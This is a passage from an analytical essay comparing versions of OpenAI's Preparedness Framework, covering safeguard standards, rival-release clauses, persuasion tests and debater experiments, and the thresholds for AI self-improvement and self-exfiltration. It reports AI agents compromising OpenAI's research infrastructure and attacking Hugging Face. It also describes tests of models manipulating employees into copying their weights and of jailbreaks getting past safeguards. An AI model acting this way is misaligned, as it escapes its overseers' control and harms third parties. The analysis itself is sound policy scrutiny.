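If the safeguards pass the check, OpenAI can release this model under either rule. The comparison doesn't apply to AI self-improvement, where OpenAI lists only security controls for models that reach High.

The last row of the table explains a widely read news report. In the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) wrote that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, whereas it had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Both statements are close to OpenAI's wording, but the "high risk" level is measured before safeguards and the "medium risk" level after them.

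The 2023 version even included a hypothetical example of such a release. In it, a newly trained model scores High in persuasion. OpenAI holds it back and adds mitigations until it scores Medium, an outside auditor confirms the result, and the company approves the release. In an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, two months before the rewrite, OpenAI (2025) still applied the Medium limit to the post-mitigation score. It counted refusals, usage monitoring and policy enforcement among the mitigations.

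The misreading is understandable because the word "post-mitigation" is easy to drop when summarising the old rule. OpenAI also blurred the new distinction when it announced the 2025 version, by referring to a rival's "high-risk system" instead of a system with High capability.

### What "sufficiently minimize" changed

In the same announcement, OpenAI promised "stronger requirements for what it means to 'sufficiently minimize' those risks". The 2023 version did not use the phrase "sufficiently minimize" and instead set a defined target, the Medium level. In biology, for example, this meant that the safeguarded model could still help experts but not beginners.

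OpenAI now called re-scoring the safeguarded model a "flawed approach", and it had good reason to stop. Stein-Perlman explained that safeguards usually work when a tester simply asks the dangerous question, but users can get around them by jailbreaking the model. A model that refuses throughout the test therefore looks harmless, even if a patient attacker could get the answers.

Under the new method, OpenAI identifies the plausible ways the harm could happen and matches safeguards to each. It then decides how to measure each safeguard and how well it has to work. The evidence might include how much effort skilled attackers need to break through, the results of a public jailbreak bounty, or how fast the company patches new jailbreaks. OpenAI can also count vetted access as a safeguard. It collects all this in a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the remaining risk.

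This is a better way to test safeguards, but it has no fixed pass mark. Stein-Perlman called the standard for High "super vague". He pointed out that safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk would be necessary and sufficient at any level of danger, so the standard doesn't specify what a High model in particular needs. The efficacy thresholds might have made it more specific, but OpenAI sets those case by case and left them out of the framework. OpenAI also warned readers not to treat its example safeguards as a definitive checklist.

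So the decision depends on SAG's judgement. SAG has three options:

- recommend the release
- ask for more tests of the safeguards
- find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones, or different conditions for the release

OpenAI did not list a plain recommendation against release, although a finding that the safeguards are insufficient has the same effect until they are improved. In the 2023 version, OpenAI had told SAG that pausing deployment or development was a last resort but might be necessary. It dropped that remark in 2025 but kept the request that SAG's recommendations be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

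Outsiders have less of a role in checking the result. In 2023, OpenAI promised independent audits of its test results and mitigations. Now it will have outsiders test its safeguards if it decides a release warrants this and good testers are available. Stein-Perlman called the new wording on outside review "weaker but more honest" because he thought OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise.

For the imaginary biology model, the threshold is the same and OpenAI must do about as much work, but more depends on the judgement of people inside the company. Mowshowitz worried less about the wording than about whether safeguards could work. He doubted that they could bring a model down to the old Medium level unless it had only just reached High, and expected them mainly to gain time.

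OpenAI has continued to use this kind of standard. Its November 2026 post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes evaluating at each stage "whether the combined protections are sufficient". According to the post, SAG "may" review these decisions. Because they include decisions about training and internal use, the word "may" does not necessarily mean that SAG has lost its role in releases.

### If a rival releases a dangerous model

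The 2025 version also has a new section on "marginal risk", the risk that OpenAI would add to what other companies have already created. If a rival has released a model that will walk anyone through making a pathogen, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model protect the public less than they would otherwise, because an attacker can use the other one. OpenAI therefore reserves the right to lower its safeguards for a capability if another developer has produced a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It has to confirm "rigorously" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

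1. It assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower than that, because a rival's release lets OpenAI reduce the safeguards it requires but not remove them all. If its own safeguards are good enough, OpenAI can release a model without waiting for a rival. The clause is broader than the news coverage suggested in one way, because it applies when a rival "might develop or release" such a system, while under OpenAI's announcement only a release counts.

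Critics thought the framework would encourage companies to compete by being less careful. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure drives the company's decisions and that none of its safety promises are "carved in stone".

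Stein-Perlman thought the section was good, even though he did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals. He reasoned that a company under pressure might weaken its safeguards anyway, and he preferred one that had promised to be open about it. He also thought the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate, if that ever happened.

Mowshowitz took a middle position. He thought the clause could discourage reckless releases, because a company gains less from one if competitors may follow, and OpenAI would be publicly pointing out the recklessness. But he wanted OpenAI to name the other company and explain what it had done. He also wanted a trusted third party to compare the safeguards, so that two companies could not each claim the other was reckless. He warned that the clause would be easy to use as an excuse, especially when the rival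 is well behind.

The disagreement depends largely on whether a second poorly protected model adds much danger once the first has been released. It could add a lot if OpenAI's model is more capable, easier to use or available to far more people. The first condition covers this, but OpenAI makes the assessment itself. Even if OpenAI meets every condition honestly, how far it can lower its safeguards depends on the least careful developer.

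OpenAI described this section in its change log as a way to "clarify our focus on marginal risk". The 2023 version had no provision for lowering safeguards because of a competitor, so the section loosens the framework, but only under certain conditions.

OpenAI may also be able to avoid the three conditions. Whenever SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI has it consider "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. SAG could accept weaker safeguards for this reason in its ordinary review, and it is not clear that OpenAI would have to announce this. OpenAI may not have intended this, but it did not explain how the two provisions fit together.

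### The affordance analysis

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed the framework using affordance theory, which studies how an object makes some actions easier and others harder for the people who use it. For instance, a car that chimes until the driver fastens the seat belt requests an action, while a car that won't start without the belt fastened demands it. The researchers classified whether each provision requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows actions by OpenAI's leadership, SAG and the board's safety committee.

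To see how much the framework covers, they compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 areas. They found that OpenAI requests evaluation in only three areas, and research, but not systematic evaluation, in three more. Two of OpenAI's three Tracked Categories, biological and chemical threats and cyber threats, fall into a single area, on cyberattacks and weapons. The third, AI self-improvement, accounts for the other two areas, on governance failure and dangerous capabilities.

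Coggins and colleagues concluded that the framework does not require OpenAI to evaluate any risk, encourages it to release models with Medium capabilities, and allows its CEO to release more dangerous ones. They argued that a capability can enable severe harm without being measurable, new or instantaneous, and recommended that OpenAI track many more risks.

The count of 3 in 24 is less damaging than it sounds, because the 24 areas include unfair discrimination, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems, and OpenAI never meant this policy to cover every AI risk. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI tests its models for bias, false statements and other problems outside the framework. Their finding about Medium is also weak. They infer that OpenAI encourages the release of Medium models because it removed the label, but it had openly allowed their release since 2023.

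Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only one version of one company's policy, considered only three groups of decision-makers, and did not systematically study how regulation or competition affects the company's actions. They also wrote that OpenAI's CEO co-leads the board's safety committee, but they relied on the 2024 announcement of the committee's creation, so this may have been out of date.

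The researchers' point about the CEO is their most solid, because it follows directly from the text. But the CEO had the same power in 2023. The researchers did not analyse the earlier version, so their results cannot show whether the rewrite weakened the framework.

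## Removal of persuasion from the tracked risks

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. It kept the other three categories from the 2023 version in some form, either with thresholds or as subjects for further research. The removal was announced and listed in the change log, so the dispute is about OpenAI's reasons.

### Four levels of persuasion

In 2023, OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation with a campaigner or a highly polished podcast, is rare because it takes so much human effort. A model could produce content up to its level of skill with almost no human effort. OpenAI therefore graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could match.

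| Level | What the model can match | Why OpenAI set the level there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Typical human content, such as a newspaper op-ed or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Like hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
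| Critical | No human equivalent: it can convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | Could help someone control nation-states, extract secrets and interfere with democracy |

OpenAI did not explain who counts as a country-wide change agent. It presumably meant a politician or activist who can shift national opinion, but it gave no method for comparing a model with such a person. This left a wide gap between Medium and High, so a model that out-argued nearly everyone it talked to could have stayed at Medium.

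### Scores and tests, 2024 to early 2025

GPT-4o barely reached Medium for persuasion in August 2024. In OpenAI's tests on political opinions, its text was no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, though it did better in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI also rated o1, o3-mini (*o3-mini system card*), deep research and GPT-4.5 Medium. No model reached High.

OpenAI based the rating for deep research on three tests:

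- ChangeMyView uses posts from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Human graders scored replies by models and by forum users for persuasiveness, from 1 to 5. A model's reply beat a randomly chosen human one about 80–90% of the time.
- In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which has been told that it has just received $100. Deep research obtained a payment in 36% of conversations.
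- In MakeMeSay, the tested model tries to get GPT-4o to say a codeword without guessing what it is. Deep research succeeded 24% of the time, less often than GPT-4o itself. o3-mini succeeded 62% of the time.

None of these tests measured whether a person changed their mind. In two of them the target was another AI model, and in ChangeMyView graders judged how persuasive a reply looked. OpenAI's 2023 sample scorecard included more ambitious tests of whether a model could get people to donate to charity, get employees to enter their passwords on a fake site, or shift someone's politics through long conversations as a digital "friend".

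OpenAI justified the Medium rating by arguing that a propagandist would prefer a cheaper and less wordy model, because deep research was slow, used a lot of computing power and had low usage limits. That may well be true, but it doesn't fit the 2023 levels, which measured how persuasive a model's content was, not how convenient the model was for a campaign.

In the same passage, OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering its approach to persuasion. It now thought the real risk also depends on how someone personalises content, distributes it and presents it to people over time. The influence operations it had found on its platform often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories seven weeks later.

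The card originally suggested that this rethink was connected to OpenAI's decision about offering deep research through its API, which lets other companies build products on a model. According to an update to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*, OpenAI said this wording was incorrect and changed the card to show that the two matters were separate. The card's section on persuasion no longer mentions the API. The original wording would have been a rare public sign that concern about persuasion had limited a release, but the corrected card shows only that OpenAI was unhappy with its tests.

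### OpenAI's reasons for the removal

OpenAI's first argument was that it already addresses persuasion elsewhere. Its Model Spec, the published document on how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. Other policies ban using them for political campaigning or lobbying, and the company investigates misuse, including influence operations.

OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". As examples of its contribution, it cited its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that develops a standard for recording where a piece of media came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. Finally, it wrote that persuasion does not fit the criteria for inclusion, because the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm.

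Usage rules work differently from the threshold they replace in the first argument. A ban on campaigning restricts what customers may do and stays the same however persuasive the models become, whereas a threshold requires OpenAI to measure how persuasive a model is and to add protection before release if the result reaches a set level.

OpenAI can also change its usage rules without changing the framework. It linked to the 12 February 2025 version of the Model Spec and did not promise to keep the ban on political manipulation. A later edit to that ban could weaken the protection that OpenAI offered in place of the persuasion category.

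### Persuasion and the five criteria

OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion fails. Its reference to the definition of severe harm suggests the severity criterion, but persuasion could fail any of the other four instead.

There is a good case that persuasion counts as net new, because that criterion takes cost and scale into account. Governments ran propaganda campaigns long before 2021, but hardly anyone could have afforded a million tailored conversations then, and OpenAI argued in 2023 that models would make skilled persuasion almost free.

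Persuasion also has a plausible path to severe harm. During an epidemic, for example, a persuasion campaign might convince enough people to refuse a vaccine that thousands die. The path is long, and other causes would contribute at every step, but OpenAI requires only that it can identify a causal pathway.

The severity criterion is harder to apply, because OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. Swinging an election is none of these in itself, although OpenAI justified the High level in 2023 by the danger to elections. But a Critical model, if it could get almost anyone to act against their own interest, might persuade a laboratory worker to release a pathogen. One such scenario is enough, so persuasion arguably meets this criterion.

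The case for excluding persuasion is stronger on measurability. Researchers can measure how much a conversation changes someone's opinion, but OpenAI wants tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. As it had noted for deep research, much of the danger comes from how people distribute and repeat a message, which a test of the model alone doesn't capture.

Mowshowitz thought the only technical ground for excluding persuasion was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion might not meet it, because a campaign takes time to change opinions and people can correct false beliefs. But he argued that persuasion could be impossible to stop once it had started, "because you (and others) would be persuaded not to", and he thought this problem would begin well below the Critical level.

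So persuasion may fail on measurability, and perhaps on remediability at the levels models had reached by 2025. This would explain why OpenAI removed the thresholds, but not why it left persuasion out of the Research Categories, which include nuclear and radiological threats even though these are difficult to test for. OpenAI said it would continue to study how persuasive its models are and how they affect people's emotional well-being, but for a Research Category, SAG also receives the findings and considers whether the framework should change.

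### Objections and the best defence

Mowshowitz had praised the 2023 version for including persuasion, which similar policies at other companies lacked, and he was "definitely not okay" with its removal. He accepted that society and other teams at OpenAI should deal with Medium risks. But he did not see how society could cope with a model at the old Critical level, even with advance warning, and he did not think OpenAI should pass on responsibility for a High model. He added that a Critical model could presumably convince the people it talked to that it was not Critical, which is a reason to start testing before models reach that level.

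His disagreement with OpenAI is mainly about timing. He described OpenAI's concerns about persuasion as "mundane and reversible" but did not expect the danger to stay that way. OpenAI can answer that it reviews its categories periodically and could bring persuasion back. But it would have to notice the change in time without the tests it no longer requires.

Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, the founder of TrueMedia, which makes tools against AI-manipulated content, told them that "downgrading deception" was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI cared mainly about revenue.

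Radsch's examples are serious, but many involve harm to individuals, and OpenAI never meant the framework to cover harm on such a small scale. Her point about authoritarian states is stronger, because a government could use a persuasive model on a whole population.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, thought it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on it. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) also noted that recent models had already risen to Medium. The scores give her concern only limited support. OpenAI's models had been at Medium since August 2024, and deep research did worse than GPT-4o at the codeword game. But the gap between Medium and High was so wide that the risk could have risen substantially without a change in level.

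Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, took a more neutral view. He said OpenAI had shifted from treating persuasion as a core risk to treating it as a matter for society, regulators and the company's usage rules, and that it was not yet clear how this would work in politics.

The best defence came from an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously. He thought it reasonable to handle disinformation through terms of service. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

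Comparing how the harms happen strengthens his argument. A single good answer about a pathogen might be enough to cause a disaster, so the protection has to be in place before anyone asks. A propaganda campaign has to reach many people, which takes time and gives OpenAI a chance to notice and close the accounts. Persuasion is also often good. Goldman and Kahn cited research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A model that explains evidence clearly will be persuasive, so a safeguard that made it less persuasive could also make it worse at teaching.

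This defence is convincing for the propaganda campaigns of 2025, but it doesn't cover a model that manipulates people without any customer asking it to, or a campaign that runs a model on its own computers, where OpenAI cannot monitor it. It also doesn't justify dropping the tests altogether, because OpenAI could have relied on monitoring and still tested each new model to learn when monitoring was no longer enough.

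### Where the parts of the category went

In 2023, OpenAI counted tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access) as part of persuasion. The 2025 version puts deception under "Undermining Safeguards", a Research Category for models that act against the protections placed on them. It puts social engineering under "Long-range Autonomy", as something a model might have to do to carry out an attack without human direction. Etzioni's phrase "downgrading deception" is therefore only partly accurate, because OpenAI still studies deception but sets no threshold for it.

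The move also narrowed the kinds of persuasion the framework covers. Both Research Categories are about what a model does on its own, so they exclude a fraudster who uses a model to write convincing messages to pensioners. Only OpenAI's usage rules and misuse investigations apply to that case.

The 2023 sample scorecard also described tests of whether a model could convince OpenAI employees to copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to a new location, or to run code with a hidden backdoor. Such tests would fit under Undermining Safeguards today. So the old persuasion category covered some of the danger Mowshowitz had in mind, in which the model manipulates the people who are supposed to control it.

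### Harmful manipulation in 2026

OpenAI brought back part of the persuasion category in May 2026, in its Frontier Governance Framework. One of the framework's four risk categories is "harmful manipulation", which covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy. OpenAI had described a similar danger in 2023 for models rated High in persuasion.

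OpenAI included harmful manipulation but set no tiers for it. It divided cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control into three tiers each and described what a model can do at each tier. It wrote only a short paragraph on harmful manipulation, calling its approach "exploratory" because the risk area is so new. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories, but says it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess this one. It also repeats the argument that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

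The newness of the field is a weak explanation. OpenAI had published four levels for persuasion more than two years earlier and had scored several models against them. One can fairly call those levels poor and the tests unconvincing, but the company could have improved them in the meantime. The new entry obliges OpenAI to name the risk in a legal document but does not commit it to any particular response if a model becomes much more persuasive.

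### AI against champion debaters

The best evidence on how persuasive the models have become appeared a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which persuaders tried to change the views or behaviour of 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and supported the study.

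In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with either an AI model or a human, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI models came from four companies and included OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4. The researchers told the models to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in an earlier study. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes that study, which tested 19 models with over 76,000 participants.

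The human persuaders had strong incentives, since the best in every group except the random members of the public could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
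| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. Later, 43 of them returned for another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They were still 4.1 points behind the AI. No individual debater or member of the public had an estimated effect higher than the AI's average.

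The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell when a claim was false.

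In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, increased them by 21.3 pence.

These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who replied from the first three experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect on donations.

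There are other reasons for caution. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for a median of 14 minutes, and few people give a political campaign that much attention. The experiments used only text, and humans might do better face to face. The result also depends on the model and the format. *This House Debates AI* describes an experiment with 100 formal debates in which Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model, won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth among 21 debaters. However, raters scored the quality of those debates, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in people's own opinions.

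On OpenAI's 2023 scale, the AI in these experiments was clearly beyond the description of Medium, since it moved opinions nearly three times as far as a randomly chosen person did. It was still far below Critical. About half of the people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, which is far from "almost anyone", and most of these proposals would not have required them to act against their own interest.

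Whether the AI reached High is a matter of interpretation. A champion debater does not have the influence of a country-wide change agent, but a model that argues better than a champion and can talk to millions of people at once might. Under the 2023 version, SAG would have had to decide on the rating. A High rating would have required OpenAI to reduce the risk to Medium before release. Limiting the speed and length of the AI's responses would probably not have been enough, because the restricted AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI does not have to consider the question, so removing persuasion from the tracked risks loosened the framework for models this persuasive.

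The experiments also weaken two of the arguments for removal. First, they show that researchers can measure persuasion directly on people, before a release if necessary, although recruiting champions is slow and expensive. Second, they cast doubt on how much OpenAI can leave to society. As Hackenburg and colleagues pointed out, if people cannot tell which claims are false, accuracy depends largely on the companies that train and deploy the models. Labeling text as AI-generated may not help much either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

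The rapid fading, however, supports OpenAI's view that this kind of harm is usually reversible. A two-point shift remaining after several months could decide a close election, but that is far less severe than thousands of deaths. No one has yet tested whether repeated conversations would make the effect last, which matters because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. Until someone does, the case for making persuasion a Research Category is stronger than the case for restoring its old thresholds.

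## From model autonomy to AI self-improvement

In 2025, OpenAI split up the model autonomy category. It kept thresholds only for AI research, under the new name AI self-improvement, and moved replication and long unsupervised operation to the Research Categories.

### The 2023 levels

OpenAI gave two reasons for tracking autonomy. Someone could use an autonomous model for large-scale misuse that adapts to its surroundings and evades attempts to stop it. A model also needs autonomy to acquire resources, improve itself or self-exfiltrate (copy its own weights out of the company).

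| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Take single steps on explicit instruction | People can easily understand the outcome |
| Medium | Reliably chain actions and acquire resources, such as renting a server; or do well-specified coding tasks in a small practice codebase | Shows a strong grasp of programming and some ability to handle real-world errors |
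| High | Do open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a production codebase that are a significant step towards self-improvement | Speeds up AI research at once, though the gains may stay limited |
| Critical | Survive and replicate "in the wild" at a profit; or self-exfiltrate past current security; or do AI research fully autonomously | People might be unable to control the model, or research could run away from them |

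OpenAI's example of a High task was using the company's internal tools to make a code change that trains a new model to be better at editing codebases. Its example of fully autonomous research was finding and validating a way to train an equally good model with half the computation. The company feared that a model capable of such research could set off an "intelligence explosion", a cycle in which an AI system improves itself and so becomes better at improving itself, faster than people can react.

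The sample scorecard illustrates how mitigation would have reduced this risk. A hypothetical model completes some freelance jobs with assistance and scores Medium, but after mitigation it fails all of them and scores Low. OpenAI would presumably have had to weaken a High model in a similar way, or limit it to trusted users, before releasing it, which would have been awkward once the company began selling coding agents.

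OpenAI wrote that it separated self-improvement from the rest of model autonomy because it is a distinct risk, in which AI capabilities could accelerate quickly in a way that is hard to track and perhaps impossible to reverse. OpenAI also uses different tests for self-improvement, and it considered the threat models for the other parts of autonomy too immature for thresholds. Mowshowitz agreed that the threats are distinct but strongly disliked the removal of thresholds for those other parts.

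### High: from a task to an effect

The 2023 threshold for High described a task, so OpenAI could test a model by giving it such a task. The 2025 threshold instead describes a model's effect on the whole company. A model is High if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

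It isn't obvious which threshold a model would reach first. A model that completes a single open-ended research task, slowly and at enormous cost, might be High under the old wording without making much difference to the company. One that saves every researcher hours of debugging each day but never finishes an open-ended task could be High only under the new wording. Mowshowitz pointed out that a model needs much less capability to help as much as an assistant would than to do the assistant's job.

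He found it odd that OpenAI hadn't given a percentage speedup for research, and guessed that giving each researcher one strong assistant would speed up the work by something like 50% or 100%. A percentage would be easier to compare over time, though OpenAI would still have to estimate how fast its researchers would have worked without the model.

He also objected to the 2024 baseline. He thought that with a 2021 baseline, OpenAI would already have been very close to High in April 2025. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for its biological and chemical High threshold in the same table, but it didn't explain why it chose a later one for self-improvement. The later baseline excludes whatever help researchers were already getting from AI in 2024.

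Stein-Perlman was less worried. He thought the new High threshold was "not too high" and that models below it weren't scary in this category. He and Mowshowitz had more serious doubts about what happens once a model reaches that threshold.

### Security controls and nothing else

For a model that reaches High in self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security controls that meet its High standard. These include strict limits on who can access the model, several layers of defence, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. The 2023 version also required hardened security at High, but OpenAI had to reduce the risk to Medium before release as well. The required response to a High rating is therefore looser than it was in 2023.

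In its rationale, OpenAI treats High as an early warning. At this level self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate", and the company needs to have made significant progress on the safety and security work it will need at Critical. On this view, a High model isn't yet dangerous enough to need special safeguards. The specific guidelines don't require more, but SAG could still ask for it, because the general rule that safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk before deployment still applies.

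Security controls mostly address theft. They make it harder for a rival or a foreign government to steal a model that speeds up research, but the acceleration would come from OpenAI's own researchers using it to build the next one, which the controls don't prevent. Stein-Perlman tentatively wished that internal use of a High model would trigger safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Mowshowitz was surprised that OpenAI requires those safeguards only in cybersecurity.

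He also noted that, with the security controls in place, the framework would let OpenAI sell access to anything short of a superhuman AI researcher. He added that he wouldn't do so in OpenAI's position, for business reasons, since competitors could use the model too. That reasoning probably holds for a model close to Critical, but it is weaker for one that has just reached High, because OpenAI's customers want to buy a good engineering assistant.

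The requirement also makes no practical difference for many models. A model that is High in biology or cybersecurity already needs the same security controls, so these guidelines require nothing further if it also reaches High in self-improvement.

### Critical: a superhuman researcher or five times the pace

Of the three routes to Critical in 2023, only autonomous research remains in the new category, and OpenAI changed its definition. A model is now Critical if it is capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI glosses as "fully automated AI R&D". Either of two indicators establishes this:

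- **Leading indicator:** the model is a superhuman research-scientist agent.
- **Lagging indicator:** the model causes a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a model generation took about twenty weeks in 2024. That roughly matches the gap between o1's full release in December 2024 and o3's in April 2025.

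How much progress OpenAI would make before it could say that the model had met the lagging indicator depends on what "several months" means. If it means three months, five times the 2024 pace would produce 5 × 3 = 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate, or a little over three generations. OpenAI would then be a year ahead of the old schedule. If it means six months, the total is 30 months of progress, or six or seven generations.

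Mowshowitz did the same calculation and got three generations, then raised his estimate to at least four because each new model could help build the next one faster. He wrote that the phrase "way too late" had never been more applicable. He had heard that OpenAI intended the lagging indicator only as a secondary backstop, but said a retroactive threshold doesn't help.

The fixed factor of five has another odd result. If a model quadrupled OpenAI's pace for a full year, the company would make four years of progress in that year, and the lagging indicator would still not apply.

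A backstop like this is tolerable only if the leading indicator works. In principle, that indicator should come first, because OpenAI can test an agent as soon as it is trained, whereas the effect on the company appears only after researchers have used the agent for months. The framework also requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, so the company does not have to wait for either indicator.

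But OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman research scientist". An agent might write better code than anyone at the company and still choose poor experiments, and it can take months to learn whether a research idea was good. According to Kumari, in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that it is becoming harder to determine how capable a model is, because it may outperform people in some areas and be difficult to evaluate in others.

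The 2023 example was much easier to check, because OpenAI could train with the model's new method and see whether it halved the computation. It also set a lower threshold. A model that does AI research by itself, about as well as an ordinary researcher, would have been Critical in 2023. Under the 2025 version, it fits the phrase "fully automated AI R&D" but meets neither of the two indicators unless OpenAI runs enough copies to reach five times the pace. Mowshowitz thought all three of the old routes to Critical were well below a superhuman researcher and already an emergency. This part of the change loosened the framework, since a model can now become more capable before it is Critical.

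The lagging indicator is hard to measure too. OpenAI doesn't say how large an improvement makes a generation, and a faster pace might come from more computing power instead of a better model. One possible measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which followed a pause in training in September 2026, proposes using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a basis for capability thresholds that all developers would share. Perplexity could show how fast models are improving, but not how much of the improvement an AI researcher had caused.

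### The missing self-exfiltration route

Under the 2023 version, a model was Critical if it could self-exfiltrate "under current prevailing security", even if it was poor at AI research. The sample scorecard included a test of whether the model could breach any important layer of defence around its own weights.

No threshold in the 2025 version mentions this ability. Mowshowitz wrote that it is still covered under cybersecurity, which is partly right. OpenAI warns there about models that could get past its sandboxing (software that confines a program) or monitoring, and about attacks on its own infrastructure. But these warnings describe the harm that strong hacking ability could do. A model could conceivably find one weakness in OpenAI's systems and copy itself out without meeting the general cybersecurity threshold.

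There is a reasonable argument for dropping the old test, which measured the model and the company's defences together. A model could stop being Critical because OpenAI had improved its security, which doesn't fit a framework whose levels now measure capability alone. But measuring both was also useful, because weak security would have made a model Critical sooner. OpenAI doesn't mention self-exfiltration in its explanation of the split.

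The issue became less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure during an incident in which they also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI would have had to ask whether these models could copy their own weights out. If they could, they would have been rated Critical regardless of their other scores. The incident isn't evidence that any model did this.

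OpenAI responded by temporarily shutting down the service that ran the training environments and later adding encryption for the saved versions of its strongest model, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card attributes the strictest of these measures to Astra's cybersecurity level, which partly supports Mowshowitz's reading.

### The research intern of September 2026

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern' to carry out*). The company announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a "research intern" as a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

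The High threshold is about the agents' total effect, and OpenAI's researchers run many at once, so intern-level agents could together match a mid-career engineer. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every human workday. If an agent-workday were worth about a third of a good engineer's day, this would add up to one such engineer per researcher.

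Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a third is a fair estimate. Running time is also a poor measure of work, because an agent can run all day without achieving anything. Other figures in the post are mixed.

- The median researcher by usage consumes more than $600 of agent computation a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The threshold refers to *every* researcher, and the benefits may be just as uneven.
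- Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.
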